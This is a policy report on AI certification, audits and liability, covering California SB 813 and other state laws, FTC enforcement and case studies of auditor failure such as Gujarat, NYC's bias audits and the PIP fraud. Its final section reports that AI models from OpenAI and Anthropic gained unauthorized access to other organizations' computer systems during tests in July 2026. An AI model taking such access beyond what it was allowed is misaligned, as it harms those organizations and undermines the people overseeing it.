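The first version of SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations, would have made certification far more valuable. Under the March 2025 text, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If one of them had certified an AI product before it injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defense that defeated the claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

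The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and noted that it also protected companies that merely used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified driving software it uses but sends its cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer.

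Supporters saw the bill as a bargain in which companies would accept stricter standards than the law required in return for less legal risk. A group of academics and other experts argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation, but that independent specialists could keep standards up to date. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, published by the bill's sponsor, Fathom, compared the certifiers to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products such as smoke alarms. Fathom's Andrew Freedman conceded in Axios' *Bill spotlight* that risk would remain, but said it would be lower than under the industry's usual standard. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify.

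Trial lawyers and the technology industry both opposed the bill, for different reasons. TechNet, an industry group, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as ISO. The California Chamber of Commerce said terms like "heightened care" were too vague. Consumer groups objected to the shield, and the committee added that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

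The Consumer Attorneys of California made the best argument against the shield. Courts can already take into account that a company followed a good safety standard. The shield would therefore have made the most difference when the standard was poor, and that is when an injured person most needs the court to consider more than the certificate.

In response, the bill's author replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. This protected developers much less, since people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption could still have mattered in AI cases, because the developer usually holds the test results and logs that an injured person would need to overcome it. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 (California Senate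 Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025), but it stalled in the Appropriations Committee on May 23, 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025).

The version of California's SB 813 that became law in September 2026 has no presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text on CalMatters. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the amendments that introduced this wording. The provision has little effect so far because the state hasn't yet published its criteria.

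Ohio has considered a stronger incentive. House Bill 628, which had committee hearings in March 2026, would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for verified AI, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The presumption would protect both developers and companies that use the AI. In its fiscal analysis, the Commission expected the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

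### Following a framework as a defense

Some state laws have rewarded companies for following a recognized framework, with or without a certificate. Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a defense to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Sellers of compliance services emphasized this defense, but the act never took effect.

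Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law has no defense based on ISO/IEC 42001, so vendors that still advertise the standard as a legal defense in Colorado are out of date. Losing the defense matters less to companies because the new law also removed their duty of reasonable care toward consumers, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. Under the new law, complying with its requirements doesn't excuse a violation of any other law.

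The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this law, a company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 might well count, although the law doesn't name it. The company has to follow the framework in practice, so a certificate would be useful evidence but wouldn't be enough on its own.

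This defense applies only to claims under the Texas law, so it doesn't cover a customer's negligence suit over an accident. The law mostly forbids deliberate wrongs, such as building AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules against a company in court, and the company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. A company that finds a violation through its own testing has a defense even if it follows no framework.

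### When a company exaggerates its certificate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including claims about certificates. It has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked the holders every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and the company settled for $200,000. The FTC has used the same law against AI companies. In December 2024 it reached a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, allegedly without the evidence to support the claim.

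A developer that used an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to advertise its model as "certified safe" would struggle to defend the claim, because the certificate must include a statement that it doesn't authorize labeling products. The penalty might still be mild, since the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking a later order. But state attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately, as California's can against large frontier developers under SB 53. A supplier that knowingly lies about a required certificate to get paid under a federal contract risks much more, because the government can sue for three times its losses.

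### Two vendors, one injury

Suppose Larkfield has an AIUC-1 certificate and a competitor, Stenwick, has none. Each company's AI agent tells a shopper in California that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The fumes injure both shoppers, who sue the companies. Each shopper wins $400,000, and each company spends another $100,000 on lawyers.

The contracts affect the shops more than the injured shoppers, who didn't sign them and aren't bound by them. Larkfield promised its shop that it would keep the certificate and give notice of any new model. If it switched models without notice, the shop can sue for breach. Stenwick made no such promise, so its shop can't bring that claim.

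Insurance makes the largest difference. Larkfield's policy covers injuries caused by wrong answers, up to $1 million including legal costs, after Larkfield pays the first $50,000. Its insurer therefore pays $450,000 of the $500,000 award. Stenwick's general liability policy excludes generative AI, so Stenwick must pay the full $500,000 itself. If it goes bankrupt, its shopper may never receive the full award. Larkfield could also have to pay the full amount itself if its policy required it to report the new model and it didn't.

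In court, both shoppers have to prove the same things. Larkfield can present its certificate as evidence of care, but the shopper's lawyer will ask whether anyone tested the model's advice about chemicals, and which version they tested. If Larkfield ignored a warning about dangerous advice in an old test report, the certification file will help the shopper. Stenwick can present its own tests, and its lack of a certificate doesn't prove carelessness, because no law required one.

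The result would have been very different under the first version of SB 813, if a designated certifier had approved Larkfield's agent:

| Version of SB 813 | Larkfield's shopper | Stenwick's shopper |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gets nothing, unless the misconduct was intentional | Gets $400,000 after proving carelessness |
| May 2025 | Must also overcome a presumption that Larkfield took due care | Same as above |
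| As enacted | Gets $400,000 after proving carelessness, though a qualifying audit may count in Larkfield's favor | Same as above |

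## How far audits and certificates can be trusted

Checking whether auditors report honestly requires repeating their measurements and comparing the results. Researchers can rarely do this, but a team in India did it for factory pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures air and water pollution at the factory in three seasons and sends a report to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. The fee averaged about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably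 not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
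- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers rechecked a sample of factories in both groups. These approximate figures, which follow from the study's estimates, show how many readings were within the legal limits:

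| System | According to the auditors | According to the rechecks | Falsely reported as within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 percentage points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors often reported figures just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the readings from rechecks.

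Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits when it worked under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

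The experiment tested all four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, because auditors under the new system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonus began. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors could still have saved money by inventing readings.

### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, limits on repeat work and penalties for false reports. California's new rules for AI auditors rely on similar safeguards and also let the developer choose and pay the auditor. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to doubt that such safeguards are enough, though factories and AI developers differ in many ways.

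Some AI tests would be fairly easy to recheck. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed all 200 attempts to break into a test network. A second team could repeat 40 of those attempts with the same model version, tools and settings. The team would have to allow for chance, because a model can fail a task one day and succeed the next. If every report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an evaluator who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked.

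An audit of a management system, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, is harder to recheck because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. A second team could still check simpler facts, such as whether the interviews took place and whether the sampled records exist.

The Gujarat factories also had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of those in the sample in the year before the experiment. If a developer faces no consequences after a bad assessment, accurate reports may not make its models any safer.

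### New York City's bias audits

The new system in Gujarat did not lead more factories to file audits. In both groups, roughly a third filed none in a given year, though some may not have had to. New York City has had much more trouble getting compliance with a similar audit requirement for AI.

The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If Pellworth's software passed 40% of men and 30% of women to the next round, women's impact ratio would be 30/40 = 0.75.

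American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Eleven employers had published both.

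The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't see how much weight either gives to the score. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell University students, so the rate could be different for other kinds of work.

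The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

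An employer with a bad result may have a financial reason to hide it. Publishing a low ratio gives applicants' lawyers evidence they might not otherwise have, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for a continuing violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the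 employer.

The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of the company's auditor, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department had found the companies through lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had at least published an audit, so employers that had published nothing escaped review.

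The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to track complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to study why it received so few. This leaves the main weakness in place, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer is using it.

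*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to look for violations itself, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power but rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading is probably more reliable because it is more recent and comes from an official review of the law.

A law that requires AI audits should therefore make it easy to tell who needs one. California's law on frontier models does this better than New York City's because it sets numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue. But a frontier developer still has to decide whether an event counts as a "critical safety incident", and officials may never hear about an event the developer decides not to report.

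### Do management certificates improve performance?

Certified companies may perform better because getting the certificate improved them, or because well-run companies were more likely to apply. Suppose certified software companies average four serious failures a year and uncertified ones average six. If the certified companies already averaged four before they applied, the certificate identifies careful companies but doesn't make them more careful.

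The certificate helps a buyer pick out the better supplier in either case. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know that certification causes improvement, because careless companies would have to get certified too.

No major study has assigned management certificates at random, so researchers compare similar companies. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. Companies that adopted it were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not mainly about safety, and the certificate was a better sign of business success than of safety.

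In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, at more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and violations and adjusted for which facilities chose to become certified.

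These results suggest that certification can do some good, but the methods can't rule out every other explanation. A new director might bring in both a certificate and better equipment, and researchers could then mistake the equipment's effect for the certificate's. The benefits may also not carry over to AI. Unlike factory managers, who know how to measure emissions, AI developers may not know how to measure the danger they are supposed to manage.

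ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in December 2023, so no certificate has yet completed its three-year cycle. To study the effect of certification, researchers would need counts of AI failures from before and after a company was certified, and the same counts for similar companies without a certificate. Many companies don't publish these counts.

### How a certifier missed the PIP fraud

In 1997 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). It later approved the design of PIP's silicone implants. These approvals allowed PIP to put the CE marking on the implants. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap homemade gel instead of the approved one.

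TÜV Rheinland inspected the breast implant maker PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. The fraud had an estimated 400,000 victims.

The evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but didn't add fake purchases of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some told investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in an audit.

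The auditors also announced their visits, and PIP's employees hid the homemade gel beforehand. The Cour d'appel (2021), an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence, held that comparing gel purchases with the number of implants would have led to unannounced inspections that would have exposed the fraud. A phone call to the supplier of the approved gel could also have confirmed that something was wrong.

TÜV Rheinland argued that it had no general duty to examine a client's accounts or make surprise visits. The EU's highest court had agreed in 2017, but added that a notified body must investigate when there are signs that a product may not comply. TÜV Rheinland also said that comparing purchases with production would have been complicated, because PIP bought many materials and might have had gel in stock. This defense is reasonable if purchases are slightly low, but much weaker for a year with no purchases.

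In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, but sent the question of damages to another court. The appeals court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004.

TÜV Rheinland's lawyer correctly objected that PIP had committed the deception, and PIP's founder was convicted of defrauding TÜV Rheinland too. Still, buyers who rely on a certificate expect some protection against dishonest manufacturers as well as disorganized ones.

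A single scandal can't show how often certifiers fail, but it does suggest that AI auditors would find it useful to compare records that different people keep for different purposes. If Pellworth's engineers recorded 14 software releases last year and its compliance team has test results for nine, the auditor should ask about the other five. At a frontier developer, an auditor could compare the list of models that went through risk assessment with the bills for computing power. The developer should explain any large training run that appears only in the bills.

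Surprise visits help catch problems that staff would tidy up before an announced audit. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing and certification companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that an EU reform would largely abolish surprise visits for medical devices. Its members have an interest in keeping these visits because they sell audits, but the PIP case supports their argument.

### The allegations against Delve

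PIP concealed its fraud from the certifier, but an anonymous whistleblower's 2026 accusations against Delve also involved auditors. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and had sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

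Delve denied supplying fake evidence. It said it gives customers templates for documenting their work, as its competitors do, and that "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve described the firms in that network as independent, accredited and widely used by other compliance companies. The whistleblower, who goes by DeepDelver, rejected Delve's reply.

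The allegations remain unproven and concern information security, not AI management. But the same risk would apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because an auditor who mostly reads documents needs to know that they describe real events. A template for the minutes of a risk meeting is harmless if the company holds the meeting and records what happened. But if the template already contains the conclusions, the company can produce convincing minutes of a meeting that never took place.

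Software can also make audits better, for instance by collecting access logs automatically every day instead of letting the company select a few. A buyer therefore shouldn't reject a supplier just for using it. Before signing a contract, it is worth asking the audit firm which records it took directly from the supplier's systems, whom it interviewed and who chose the sample. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may face the legal consequences.

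### The July 2026 incidents as a test of AI certificates

In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests. If the developers' certificates covered those tests, the incidents would raise questions about what the auditors had examined.

OpenAI's public compliance list has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. The list is organized by business product, so it doesn't show whether any of the listed assessments covered the computers and procedures that OpenAI uses to test its models.

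Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its public description of the scope, "our AI management system", doesn't show whether the certificate covers tests of models before release or tests by outside organizations. Finding out would require the exact wording on the certificate, which might be just as general.

The public descriptions therefore don't show that a certificate covered the operations where the incidents arose, so the incidents aren't evidence that certification failed or that it works.

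A buyer can ask Anthropic whether the certificate's scope includes model testing and the computers used for it. If it does, the buyer can ask Schellman, the certifier, whether it has looked into the incident. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows certifiers to make extra visits at short notice, for example to investigate complaints, so Schellman could have done this without waiting for the yearly audit. An incident alone doesn't prove that an earlier audit was poor, because auditors work from samples and a well-managed company can still make mistakes. But if the tests were within the scope, the next audit should examine what went wrong and whether Anthropic has corrected it.
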